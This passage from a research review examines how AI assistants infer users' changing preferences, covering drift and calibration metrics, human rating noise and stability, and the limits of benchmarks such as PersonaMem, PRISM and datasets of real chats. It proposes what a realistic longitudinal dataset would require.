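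Qiu and colleagues used another kind of repeated test in their flight experiment. After every round, they asked the model to choose a flight from each of 100 new sets without telling it which choices were right, so they could measure what it had learned without giving it more evidence. Extending the experiment from five rounds to 30 did not meaningfully improve the models' performance, so their early plateau wasn't simply due to a shortage of examples. People who took the assistant's place improved from 39% to 47% over five rounds.

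A procedure for measuring estimation drift in long conversations could combine these methods:

1. **Fix the preferences.** Create several hundred simulated users whose preferences never change, and give the model evidence of each preference at a known turn. With 400 users, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about five points. Many questions about a few users would not give the same precision.
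2. **Choose when to ask.** Test the model just after the evidence, then after perhaps 10, 50, 100 and 300 turns that contain no further evidence about the preference.
3. **Ask in a copy of the conversation.** Discard the copy after each test. If the question and answer stayed in the history, they could remind the model of the preference or introduce an error that affected later tests.
4. **Measure beliefs and choices separately.** Tsvilodub and colleagues distinguish the option a model recommends, the probability it gives each option, and its belief about what the user wants. Drift in the first but not the third would point to an unapplied preference.
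5. **Plot error and calibration at each turn.** Error can be the share of users whose preference the model gets wrong. Calibration compares the model's confidence with how often it is right.

Researchers should also tell the model that the user's preferences are fixed. If they don't, they should compare its estimates with those of an update rule that includes a chance of change, like the one applied to Nadia earlier. Otherwise, they would count justified uncertainty about the user's current preferences as drift.

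For calibration, *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep (2026)* proposes calculating the usual calibration error separately at each turn. At turn T, researchers group the answers by confidence and compute:

ECE@T = Σ_k (n_k / N) · | accuracy_k − confidence_k |

Here n_k is the number of answers in group k, and N is the total number of answers at that turn. An invented example shows why both curves matter. For simplicity, each model is equally confident about every user at a given turn:

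| Turns since the evidence | Correct, both models | Confidence, model A | Calibration error, A | Confidence, model B | Calibration error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| 100 | 70% | 70% | 0 | 90% | 20 points |
| 300 | 60% | 60% | 0 | 90% | 30 points |

Both models become less accurate about the user's preference at the same rate. Model A's confidence also falls, which can trigger a question to the user when it gets too low. This wouldn't work for model B, because its confidence stays high as its answers get worse.

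Confidence is hard to measure reliably. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, found that common methods had difficulty producing estimates that matched accuracy at each turn or rose as information accumulated. The confidence a model reports may also differ from its internal estimate. In strategic games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that beliefs decoded from models' internal activity initially followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the beliefs the models stated. Both became less consistent with the rule as the games went on.

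One way to help explain any drift is to give the model the same evidence in a fresh prompt, without its own earlier replies. If its estimate is accurate there but not in the running conversation, the conversation is causing the error. Samanta and colleagues found such an effect when models judged 100 personal disputes from Reddit. Models that discussed a dispute with a simulated version of the poster were less likely to blame the poster than models that only read the same facts.

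The other comparison gives each user a twin, who has the same history until a life event changes the twin's preference. For example, Nadia keeps her old job and still wants every step, while her twin is promoted and wants short answers. If an assistant sends both of them a two-page answer, it has failed to update for the twin. If it sends both a three-line answer, its estimate of Nadia's preference has drifted.

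## How stable people's own preferences are

A researcher decides what Nadia and her twin want, so the right reply is always known. Real people may rate the same thing differently two weeks apart because their preference changed, because they answered carelessly, or because they had no settled view. How often each happens affects how readily an assistant should revise its picture of a user and the highest score it could reach.

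### Ratings before and after a planned event

Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks to decide how often life events should change the preferences of HorizonBench's simulated users. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. Some were concrete, such as spicy food or crowded places, and others concerned values, such as seeking recognition. At each survey, participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those too. At the next survey, they said whether the event had happened and rated the six again. The study produced 83,024 ratings and 960 reports on planned events.

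The analysis covers the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings. An event counted as changing preferences if two to five of its six ratings moved by at least three points. By this rule, 17.5% of events did so, with a 95% interval of 13.2% to 21.9%. The rate depends heavily on the size of move required:

| Smallest move that counts | Share of events | Ratings moved in those events, out of six | Average move of those ratings |
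|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.9 | 1.57 points |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.0 | 2.60 points |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.6 | 3.64 points |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.6 | 4.45 points |

Li and colleagues do not report how often ratings move this far when no event takes place. Cancelled and delayed events could have provided that comparison, but the estimate does not include them.

The gap matters because random movement alone could produce a sizeable rate. Suppose events have no effect, and each rating has the same independent chance of moving three points or more between surveys. If that chance is 5%, the rule would still count 3% of events as changing preferences. At 10% it would count 11%, and at 13% it would count about 18%, which equals the observed rate.

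The ratings seem to have moved together more than independent noise would explain. In the events that counted, 2.6 ratings moved on average, while noise at the 13% level would give about 2.2. The event could have caused this, but so could a participant's mood or haste on the day of the survey. Nobody can say how much of the 17.5% the events caused until someone applies the same rule to the cancelled events and checks how far the 52 regular ratings move between surveys. The released data would allow both.

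The participants picked both the events and the preferences they thought the events might affect, so the rate for an arbitrary preference is probably lower. The estimate covers only the following two weeks, so a preference that lasted only that long counts the same as a permanent one. A planned trip may also affect people differently from an unexpected promotion. The sample was unusual because 139 of the 160 participants worked in data annotation or AI training, and all but one were under 40.

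The participants also forecast their own later ratings. Economists have found that people overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones, a pattern called projection bias. Comparing the forecasts with the later ratings could test for this directly. If the bias holds here, Nadia's assurance that she will always want short answers is weaker evidence of what she will want next year than it sounds.

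### What the base rate implies

Suppose a preference really has a 17.5% chance of changing. The odds against a change are then 0.825 to 0.175, or about 4.7 to 1. An assistant should switch only if its evidence is at least 4.7 times as likely if the preference has changed as if it has not. This assumes that switching wrongly harms the user as much as wrongly staying put.

However, the 17.5% is a rate per event. An average of 2.61 of the six ratings moved in the events that counted, so the chance that a given rating moved is about 0.175 × 2.61 / 6, or 7.6%. The true figure is somewhat higher, because this leaves out events in which only one rating moved or all six did. At 7.6%, the evidence has to be about 12 times as likely if the rating changed as if it didn't before a change is as likely as not.

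HorizonBench itself has a very different mix, with 59% of its questions about preferences that have changed. The table applies each rate to Nadia's remark about phones and meetings, which is again three times as likely from someone who now wants brevity:

| Chance of change before the remark | Source of the rate | How many times likelier the evidence must be | Chance of change after the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
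| 7.6% | One preference linked to an event | 12 | 20% |
| 17.5% | Published rate per event | 4.7 | 39% |
| 59% | HorizonBench questions | 0.7 | 81% |

If preferences change as often as they do in the benchmark, an assistant should assume that a preference has changed unless the evidence suggests otherwise. With real users, that assumption would make it drop many preferences they still hold.

The 59% covers all changes since the user first expressed the preference, which may be months earlier in the simulated life. But at 7.6% per event, a preference would have to go through about 11 relevant events to have a 59% chance of changing. Test designers have good reason to include many changes, since they need enough questions about them, but a model tuned on that mix could learn to expect change too often. Because Li and colleagues report accuracy separately for changed and unchanged preferences,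 readers can reweight the scores to a more realistic rate of change.

### Noise in people's answers

People don't always give the same answer twice, even when their preference stays the same. Suppose that Nadia has a fixed preference between two replies, and that each time a researcher asks, she names the one she really prefers with probability a. She repeats herself if both answers are right or both are wrong, so the repeat rate r is:

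r = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives:

a = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

If a user gives the same answer 85% of the time when asked again, each answer matches her actual preference about 92% of the time. A model that always predicted her actual preference would therefore match a single recorded answer only about 92% of the time. The remaining 8% or so would be counted as model errors, even though they come from the user's inconsistent answers.

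The 92% ceiling assumes that she is equally reliable on every choice, and it is the highest ceiling that fits an 85% repeat rate. She might instead be certain about 70% of choices and choose at random on the rest. She would still repeat herself 85% of the time (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), but a perfect model would match only 85% of her answers. Asking her three times and taking the majority answer would raise the ceiling to 98% in the first case. In the second it would stay at 85%, because she has no underlying preference on the choices she makes at random.

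*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a rare measurement of this noise in real users of an assistant. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs of replies to their own questions, without seeing their earlier choices:

| First judgement | Preferred the same reply again | Ceiling if errors are independent and equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) | 71% |
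| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) | 85% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) | 80% |

Participants repeated their slight preferences barely more often than chance, so the researchers tested their models only on strong ones. Their own reward model predicted 72.8% of those correctly, about 12 points below the estimated ceiling of 85%. But with only 46 strong comparisons, the repeat rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 60% to 84%, which puts the ceiling between 72% and 91%. The model may therefore be almost as accurate as the data allow, or far from it. Participants could also answer "about the same", and doing so the second time presumably counted as a mismatch, which would make them look less consistent than they would in a forced choice.

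Answers can be much more stable than this when people are asked for an opinion twice within a short time. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations with AI, opinions given at the start and end of the study correlated at 0.94 among participants who did not talk to the AI. No general repeat rate applies to every benchmark, so each benchmark needs one measured with the same kind of question over the same interval.

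Noise can also look like preference change. Suppose researchers record 1,000 two-way preferences and ask again a month later, and people give the same answer 85% of the time when their preference has not changed. If 100 of the preferences have really reversed, 85 of those will show a different answer, as will 135 of the 900 that stayed the same. More than 60% of the 220 apparent changes would then be false. An assistant scored against those records would lose points for correctly inferring that a preference had not changed.

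### Whether there is a fixed preference to find

The ceiling calculation assumes that a preference exists before anyone asks about it. The psychologist Paul Slovic questioned this assumption in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), arguing that people often work out what they prefer while answering, so the way a researcher asks affects the answer.

The best-known evidence involves bets. Many people choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize. When asked to price each bet, many of the same people set a higher price on the one with the large prize. Careless answers would produce reversals in both directions about equally, but the reversals are mostly in this direction. People seem to focus more on the odds when they choose and more on the prize when they set a price.

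Similarly, if the assistant asks Nadia whether she would like to see the working, she may say yes because it sounds like good practice. But if it shows her a two-page answer and a three-line answer on her phone, she may pick the short one. Both responses could be sincere. On Slovic's view, the assistant should predict what she will choose from the options it is about to offer, rather than search for one true preference behind both responses.

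Suppose researchers ask some people the same question twice and ask others two differently worded versions of it. Differences between each person's two answers in the first group show how noisy the answers are. Any additional differences in the second group come from the wording, and a model that knows the wording can learn to predict them. Treating all the differences as random noise would set the ceiling on a model's accuracy too low.

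By contrast, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed in 1977 that tastes are stable and that apparent changes in taste come from accumulated experience. On that account, Nadia may have valued her time the same way all along. She needed every step in January because she was new to statistics, and by July she had learned enough to do without them. The assistant should send three lines on either account, but if her experience explains the change, she might want every step again when she starts an unfamiliar topic.

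### Traits and states

In a related debate about personality, psychologists distinguish traits, which are lasting characteristics of a person, from states, which are how the person thinks, feels or acts in one situation. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* that "state beats trait". Li and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to model preferences as changing states.

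The evidence comes from 1,667 Reddit users, with three posts from each user, each in a different forum. Software extracted features from each post, and GPT-4o then filled in questionnaires on personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk as if it had written the post. The users themselves answered no questions. Across 26 scales, differences between people accounted for 26% to 28% of the variation, and differences between posts by the same person accounted for the rest.

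The larger share, the variation within people, includes measurement error as well as the effect of the situation. The smaller share, the variation between people, is inflated because people's averages differ partly by chance with only three posts each, as Harry and colleagues acknowledge. Even if people did not differ at all, their three-post averages would have a third of the variance of single posts. A calculation that ignored this would put the share between people at (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25%, which is almost the published figure. Two of the same researchers, Harry and Feng (2026), later corrected for this in *Personas Are Not People* and found that about 1% of the variation in the five personality scores lay between people.

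One Reddit post, scored by software, probably reveals almost nothing lasting about its author, so it would be a mistake to conclude that personality hardly matters. The study extracted features using word lists and, separately, a language model, and the two sets of scores for the same scale had an average correlation of only 0.06. Harry and colleagues argue that noise cannot explain their result because the shares were so similar on all 26 scales, but pure noise would also give about 25% on every scale. They have better evidence that situations have some effect, since posts in a forum about depression scored higher on neuroticism, as they had predicted, but that does not show how much of the variation situations explain.

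Older research offers a firmer case for both sides. Harry and colleagues cite work by the psychologist William Fleeson, who found that differences between people typically account for 20% to 40% of the variation in how they express personality traits. Most of the variation was therefore within people, but their averages can still be very stable. If the share for a single observation is s, the corresponding share for the average of n observations is:

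n × s / (1 + (n − 1) × s)

If s is 30%, lasting differences between people would account for 81% of the variation in averages of ten observations, and 93% in averages of 30. An assistant could infer little about Nadia's usual taste from one choice, but a lot from 30 choices in varied situations. It would still need to consider the current situation to infer what she wants today.

These are personality scores, and none of the studies measured what length of answer people prefer. The scores still raise a doubt about simulated users. Harry and Feng had Claude Haiku 4.5 play the Reddit users from fixed written profiles, and 91% of the variation in its personality ratings lay between the simulated people. Naming the forum in the prompt lowered this to 80%. The 1% for real users is not fully comparable, because the simulated users rated themselves while software estimated the real users' scores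 from their posts. But even Fleeson's figures are far below 80%. Many of the benchmarks described so far rely on simulated users with written profiles, who are probably more consistent than the people they represent.

### Changes that the assistant causes

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) studied induced change over several weeks, using 3,080 conversations between 770 Italian adults and language models. Each participant had one ten-turn conversation a week for four weeks, always on the same topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation). The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3 or Mistral Large.

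After every conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also said how they would split an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity concerned with the topic.

The *Talk2AI* dataset can be used to study induced changes in opinion. Carrillo and colleagues describe the dataset and check its questionnaires, but they do not report how far opinions moved or whether any model was more persuasive than the others.

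The study's design also limits what later analyses could find. Nobody recorded participants' opinions before the first conversation, and no group answered the questions without talking to a model. If someone reports a new view of climate change in the third week, the cause could be the model, the news, or having to write about the subject every week. The question about changed opinions relies on participants to judge the cause, and it does not record the direction of the change. In one published example, a participant gave 100 for being convinced of the initial arguments and 50 for how much the conversation had changed their opinion. The conversation may have strengthened a view they already held, but the ratings are not enough to confirm that.

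The random assignment does allow a comparison between models. If people who talked with one model reported more change than people who talked with another, the model would be the likely reason. But only 770 of the 2,644 people who registered remain in the final data. If people who disagreed with one model dropped out more often than people who disagreed with the others, that model would look more persuasive than it was.

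The conversations were also unlike everyday use. The models had a hidden instruction to point out fallacies in the user's arguments and later never to let the user change the subject, while participants saw on-screen prompts encouraging them to challenge the model. Views on health misinformation are also not preferences in the sense used here. The €100 question comes closest, but no real money was at stake.

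A comparison group separates a model's influence from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), adults in the UK rated political statements before and after talking with a model that tried to persuade them. The study measured the model's influence as the difference between their final opinions and those of a group that had no persuasive conversation. *The AI's Poker Face* used the same kind of comparison and found that opinions shifted in every group that talked with an AI. The 0.94 correlation in its comparison group alone would not have shown that the AI caused these shifts, because a correlation stays just as high if everyone's opinion moves by the same amount.

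These experiments show that a conversation with a model can change people's opinions. They don't establish whether an assistant that only tries to be useful gradually changes what its users like. Shi and colleagues' 28-day trial comes closer to answering that question, because personal conversations with ChatGPT made people more inclined to choose an AI over a person.

Researchers could test Nadia's case by recruiting people who say they want every step, then randomly giving half of them short answers for a month and the other half every step. Both groups would rate short and long answers before and after the month, outside the assistant. If the first group's ratings of short answers rose more than the second group's, the assistant would have caused the difference. The second group would also show how much ratings drift in a month when the assistant does nothing to change them.

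## What existing conversation datasets can test

A trial like that would record what people say to an assistant and, separately, what they prefer when someone asks them elsewhere. Most existing datasets contain only one of the two. What a dataset can test depends on where its ground truth comes from:

- **Simulated users** have preferences that researchers assigned, so these datasets can test whether a model finds, updates and applies a preference known to be in the text. They can't show how often real preferences change, or how people hint at them.
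- **Records of real chats** show how people phrase requests and react to replies. They hold no separate record of what anyone wanted, so they can't show whether the assistant understood it.
- **Human feedback** comes from people who rate or compare replies. It can test whether a model predicts those ratings, but a rating rarely reveals which preference lay behind it.

### How PersonaMem builds a user's history

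PrefEval, RealPref and CUPID place assigned preferences in conversations. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersonaMem, a benchmark that also gives each simulated user a life story explaining why their preferences change.

GPT-4o starts from a short description of a person and adds a timeline of education, work and other events. For each of 15 topics, such as food, travel or therapy, it writes some initial preferences, later changes and the reason for each change. For example, one user likes pizza but switches to other dishes because of a gluten allergy. GPT-4o then expands each stretch of the timeline into a session of 15 to 30 turns. It has to name the event behind each turn before writing it, and afterwards it checks the session for events it left out.

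Sessions have to stay in order only within a topic, so the researchers can interleave topics in many ways without generating new text. Twenty personas therefore yield more than 180 histories, each with 10, 20 or 60 sessions and up to about a million tokens.

Each history ends with a new message from the user, and the model chooses one of four replies. Only one reply fits the user's current situation. The others use outdated or irrelevant information. There are about 6,000 questions, of seven types:

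| What the reply has to do | Mean accuracy of 15 models (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|
| Recall why a preference changed | 72% |
| Trace how a preference changed | 62% |
| Recall a fact the user shared | 46% |
| Acknowledge the latest preference | 43% |
| Recommend something that fits the preference | 43% |
| Apply a known reason in a new situation | 36% |
| Suggest something the user has not tried | 18% |

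The models date from early 2025 or before, and the best three scored 52% overall. They were better at recounting how a preference had changed than at using the latest preference. Jiang and colleagues suggest that going through all the changes helps a model work out the current preference. The wrong options may also have been easier to spot for some question types. The models did worse than chance at suggesting something new, perhaps because they favoured options they recognised from the history.

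When three people checked 90 of the questions, they judged the intended reply correct in 97.8% of cases and the best of the four in 90.0%. But some intended replies rely on weak inferences. For example, one user likes a yoga class because it has a fixed weekly schedule and later has no time to cook, and the intended reply is to suggest weekly bento deliveries. All 6,000 questions also concern the same 20 personas, so scores could be noticeably different with another 20 personas.

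### PersonaMem-v2 and hidden preferences

*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) raised the number of personas to 1,000, with more than 20,000 preferences, and hid most of the preferences inside other tasks. For example, a user who asks for help with an email may reveal eating habits in the draft. GPT-5 turned each preference into an exchange of two to six turns, and the researchers joined these exchanges into a history of up to 32,000 tokens per user. A longer version adds conversations about code and mathematics to reach 128,000 tokens.

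Some messages describe another person's tastes, and some ask the assistant to forget a preference. About 30% of the generated questions passed the automatic checks, which left 5,000 for testing and 20,000 for training and validation.

The paper puts the accuracy of leading models at 37% to 48% in its abstract and at 40% to 55% for the GPT-5 models in its results. GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6% on multiple-choice questions and 46.2% on open-ended ones. The breakdown by type of preference, averaged over six OpenAI models, is more informative:

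| Type of preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fits a stereotype of the user's group | 48.9% |
| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Goes against the stereotype | 33.0% |
| Never changes | 40.1% |
| Changes during the history | 35.4% |
| Belongs to the user | 42.1% |
| Belongs to someone else | 17.5% |

The models did best when the user's preference matched what their background would suggest, so part of the models' score probably comes from guessing. They often mistook someone else's preference for the user's own. For example, if Nadia pasted in a colleague's email asking for a full report, an assistant making this error would conclude that she likes long answers. The gap between fixed and changed preferences is less certain, because accuracy on changed preferences varied by about ten points across models and history lengths.

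Cutting the history from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens did not significantly improve accuracy, and the researchers conclude that models are limited by reasoning rather than by memory for long texts. But the cut removed only code and mathematics, which a model can easily ignore, and still left 32,000 tokens to search. HorizonBench is a stronger test of this conclusion because it cut each history down to the relevant conversations.

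A small model, Qwen3-4B, scored 53.8% on the multiple-choice questions after training on 18,000 questions about other personas. It scored 55.2% when it also learned to keep a note of at most about 2,000 tokens and answered from that note. Both scores were higher than GPT-5-Chat's. But GPT-5 wrote both the training and test questions, so the small model may have learned how GPT-5 hides preferences in text, which could differ from how people reveal them.

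### How simulated users differ from real ones

Several teams have compared simulated users with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses τ-bench, which tests an agent on customer requests for an airline or a shop, normally with a language model playing the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the same customers in 165 tasks, with the same agent, and compared them with 31 simulators.

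| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulators also tended to give all their details at the start and complained less when something went wrong. The researchers combined six measures of similarity, covering behaviour, task success and ratings of the agent, into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

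These differences affect how good an agent looks. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran the shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overstated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the error. Simulated users worked least well as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

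A scripted right answer can be doubtful too. τ-bench checks success by comparing the final database with the expected one. In Zhou's study, human customers judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and judged a third of those that passed to be only partly successful or unsuccessful. They couldn't see the database, so some were probably mistaken. But the check also rejects alternative solutions that would have satisfied the customer.

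More detailed personas may not make simulated users more realistic. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave seven simulated users the task from each of 1,000 real conversations. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while the six prompt-based simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. These simulators also praised the assistant more and volunteered more about their relationships, past and plans. The personal details GPT-5.2 gave differed more from real users' when it had a persona written to suit the task (91.5, where 0 is a perfect match) than when it played a generic user (58.0). GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 showed the same pattern.

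Tests of preference inference usually start from a detailed persona, so simulated users may reveal more about themselves than real users do. A simulated user might mention her promotion, phone and meetings in one sentence, while a real user might type only "rota for next week pls", from which the assistant can infer nothing about her preferences. Scores on implicit preferences may therefore be too high, though none of these studies measured whether they are.

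*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) contains 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with an assistant on a maths problem or a document, then rated the assistant. GPT-4o repeated these tasks in the role of the user, and a language model rated the assistant. Giving GPT-4o a profile of how each person wrote and behaved raised the correlation between these ratings and the human ones from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. This simulation cost less than 3% as much as using people.

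These profiles came from the same conversations the simulator had to imitate, whereas the personas in Liu and Yun's study were invented to fit the task. A researcher needs a conversation from a particular person to write such a profile. The correlations also compare 27 group averages, such as one assistant's mean rating on hard problems, so they are weak evidence about any one person. Among pairs of people who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, 78.5% gave different ratings, and 41.9% differed by more than one point out of ten.

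A language model's rating of how realistic simulated users seem is no substitute for comparing them with people. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge gave simulated users a higher average score than the reference dialogues, 0.851 to 0.772, partly because the simulated dialogues were longer. Simulators are also hard to fix with instructions. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a persona prompt based on their findings, some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

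All these comparisons concern single conversations. The people in the customer service studies were acting out assigned goals, so even they were not expressing their own preferences. No one has tested whether simulated users change their minds over months as people do, and the comparison of personality ratings described earlier suggests that they are too consistent.

### What records of real chats leave out

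WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M avoid the problem of artificial speech because they record real users' conversations with chatbots. WildChat comes from people who chose to use free GPT-based chat services on Hugging Face. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from visitors to a demo of the model Vicuna and to Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. Both datasets can show what people ask for, how much they explain, and how often they complain or rephrase.

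But a log that ends with the two-page reply to Nadia doesn't show whether she was satisfied, gave up, or left for a meeting. If a researcher had a model label the log with her likely preference, the label would be another inference from the same text, and a second model might give the same label because it made the same mistake.

The logs also depend on how they were collected. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven datasets. They removed duplicates and giveaways such as placeholders for names, then trained a classifier to identify the source from the user's messages alone. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. With only WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and HH-RLHF (for which Anthropic paid crowdworkers to talk to a model), it was right 83% of the time.

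Differences in subject explain little of this. Matching WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M on topic, purpose, type of follow-up and length reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 78.7% to 74.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

A model trained to imitate users picks up these differences. Suh and Chang trained one such user model on each dataset. They gave every user model the same 100 school maths problems and had it reveal each problem bit by bit to two assistants:

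| Source of the user model's training data | Solved with Qwen2.5-14B | Solved with Llama 3.1 8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 9.6% | 10.0% | −0.4 points |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 18.2% | 17.6% | 0.6 points |
| ShareChat (publicly shared chats) | 26.8% | 22.0% | 4.8 points |
| ShareGPT (shared ChatGPT histories) | 24.8% | 14.4% | 10.4 points |

The scores are low partly because the user models had to keep each message to 25 words and could not copy out the problem. The differences between rows matter more than the low scores. On the same problems, the same two assistants look equally good with simulated users trained on WildChat, but the larger one looks clearly better with users trained on ShareGPT.

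This also complicates the case for training simulators on real messages. In Liu and Yun's comparison, UserLM, a model trained on WildChat, behaved most like real users, but many of those users came from WildChat too. Similarly, on each of the seven datasets in Suh and Chang's study, the user model trained on that dataset predicted users' messages best. In Zhou's customer service tasks, UserLM scored 62.0 on the similarity index, well below the best general-purpose model.

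Their experiment can't show which dataset is closest to typical use, or whether payment, recruitment or the date of collection caused the differences. It covered only English conversations and did not test preferences. A user model could still learn from its source data how often people correct a reply they dislike, and this would affect the results of a preference inference test that used the model. Repeating the test with user models from several sources would show how large the effect is.

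### What people's own ratings add

PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) links what people say they want to how they rate actual replies. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, described their preferences in a survey, then talked with language models and rated the replies in 8,011 conversations.

PRISM's survey is separate from its conversations, so researchers can test whether people's stated preferences predict their ratings. If a participant said she valued thorough answers but rated short ones highest, PRISM would include both facts, but the data wouldn't show which one an assistant should follow. PRISM also has only about five conversations per person, which is too few to distinguish a change in preference from a difference in topic or an inconsistent rating.

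*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes more conversations from each person and a rating for almost every reply. The researchers recruited 115 native Chinese speakers, many of them students, who held 1,833 conversations about recipes, gifts, travel or learning a skill. The researchers set the tasks but told participants to follow their own needs and preferences. After each conversation, participants rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 5 and chose a reason for any rating of 3 or below.

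The researchers then tried to predict the ratings. For each type of task, a language model read how the same person had rated replies in the other three types, wrote notes on what satisfied that person, and used the notes to predict the person's ratings for that type. The last column below shows how well each method found the replies that people had rated 3 or lower. Like the CUPID scores, this score combines precision and recall, but it ranges from 0 to 1.

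| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the person's ratings | Finding unsatisfactory replies |
|---|---|---|
| A general scoring guide | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| The person's rating of the most similar past reply | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Notes on the person's past ratings | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Knowing the person clearly improves the predictions, but they remain poor. Participants were dissatisfied with about 16% of replies, so a rule that flagged every reply would score about 0.27 in the last column. Copying one past rating gives most of the gain in correlation, so some of what carries over between tasks may be how generously a person rates rather than what they like. Subtracting each person's average rating before comparing would help separate the two.

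The reasons for low ratings are more informative about preferences, but the list had no option for too much detail. Participants could choose too little detail, too little variety, a missed requirement, a plan that would not work in practice, or "other". Nadia would have to choose "other" to complain about a two-page reply, so the data can identify people who want more detail but not those who want less.

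Wang and colleagues also use their method to rank new models, by predicting how 90 of the participants would have rated the models' replies at 300 points in old conversations. Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked above GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The evidence for this ranking is weak, because no participant saw those replies and the predictor's correlation with real ratings is 0.36. The researchers recommend this method only for screening models before a study with people.

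Other datasets follow the same people for longer. *RealCompanion* (2026) contains every message that ten people sent to an AI companion over months. *MemUse* (2026) asked participants to write about 2,000 words to an assistant every month, on anything they liked, and to rate each session from 1 to 7. It randomly assigned one of seven memory set-ups to each session, so the ratings can show whether a set-up made people more satisfied, which ordinary logs can't. The ratings don't identify which preference the assistant remembered or missed. *MemUse* kept 1,270 sessions from 29 people after removing nine people who gave nearly the same rating every time and two whose writing was unsuitable.

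*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* takes its participants' memory profiles from their own ChatGPT use, but those profiles summarize the past without recording how it unfolded. The paper calls for data that follow people over time and across conversations, documents and everyday activities. Such data are scarce partly because of privacy, which Guo and colleagues cite as a reason RealPref uses simulated users.

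Of the datasets compared below, the 13-week ratings come closest to a full record of changing preferences, but the people who gave those ratings never talked to an assistant. People's choices have no real consequences in any of the datasets.

| Dataset | Real people | Same person over months | Ground truth independent of the chat | Recorded changes | Choices with consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
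| PersonaMem and PersonaMem-v2 | No | Simulated | Yes, assigned | Yes, scripted | No |
| WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | Yes | Not by design | No | No | Not recorded |
| PRISM | Yes | No, about 5 conversations each | Yes, a survey | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No, about 16 conversations each | Partly, users' own ratings | No | No |
| *MemUse* | Yes | Yes | Partly, a rating per session | No | No |
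| Talk2AI | Yes | Four weeks | Yes, questionnaires | Self-reported | No, imaginary money |
| 13-week ratings (Li and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes, no chat involved | Yes | No |

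## What a realistic dataset of human preferences would require

When Nadia objects to a two-page answer in July, her transcript fits several explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would need a different kind of evidence for each:

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The assistant missed or ignored what she wants | A record of her preferences from outside the chat |
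| She answers such questions inconsistently | Her answer to the same question a few days later |
| Her promotion changed what she wants | Dated life events, and people whose planned event fell through |
| The assistant changed what she wants | Users who got a different assistant at random |
| She asks for short answers but would not choose them | Choices with real consequences |
| The researchers' questions changed what she wants | Users who answered fewer surveys |

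All of this data has to come from the same people over several months. If each piece comes from different people, researchers can't link a change in someone's preferences to its cause.

### Ordinary conversations and a separate record

People who chat about an assigned topic have little reason to mention a promotion. Researchers should therefore record volunteers' conversations with the assistants they already use, for tasks they already have. They should pay volunteers for surveys, not conversations, because paying per conversation encourages unnecessary ones. Wang and colleagues paid 8 to 10 yuan per conversation, or about 15,000 to 18,000 yuan in total.

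The larger drawback of ordinary use is that it produces useful tests slowly. If Nadia asks three questions a day and one in 20 involves a preference the researchers are tracking, she provides about one test a week, or about 26 in six months.

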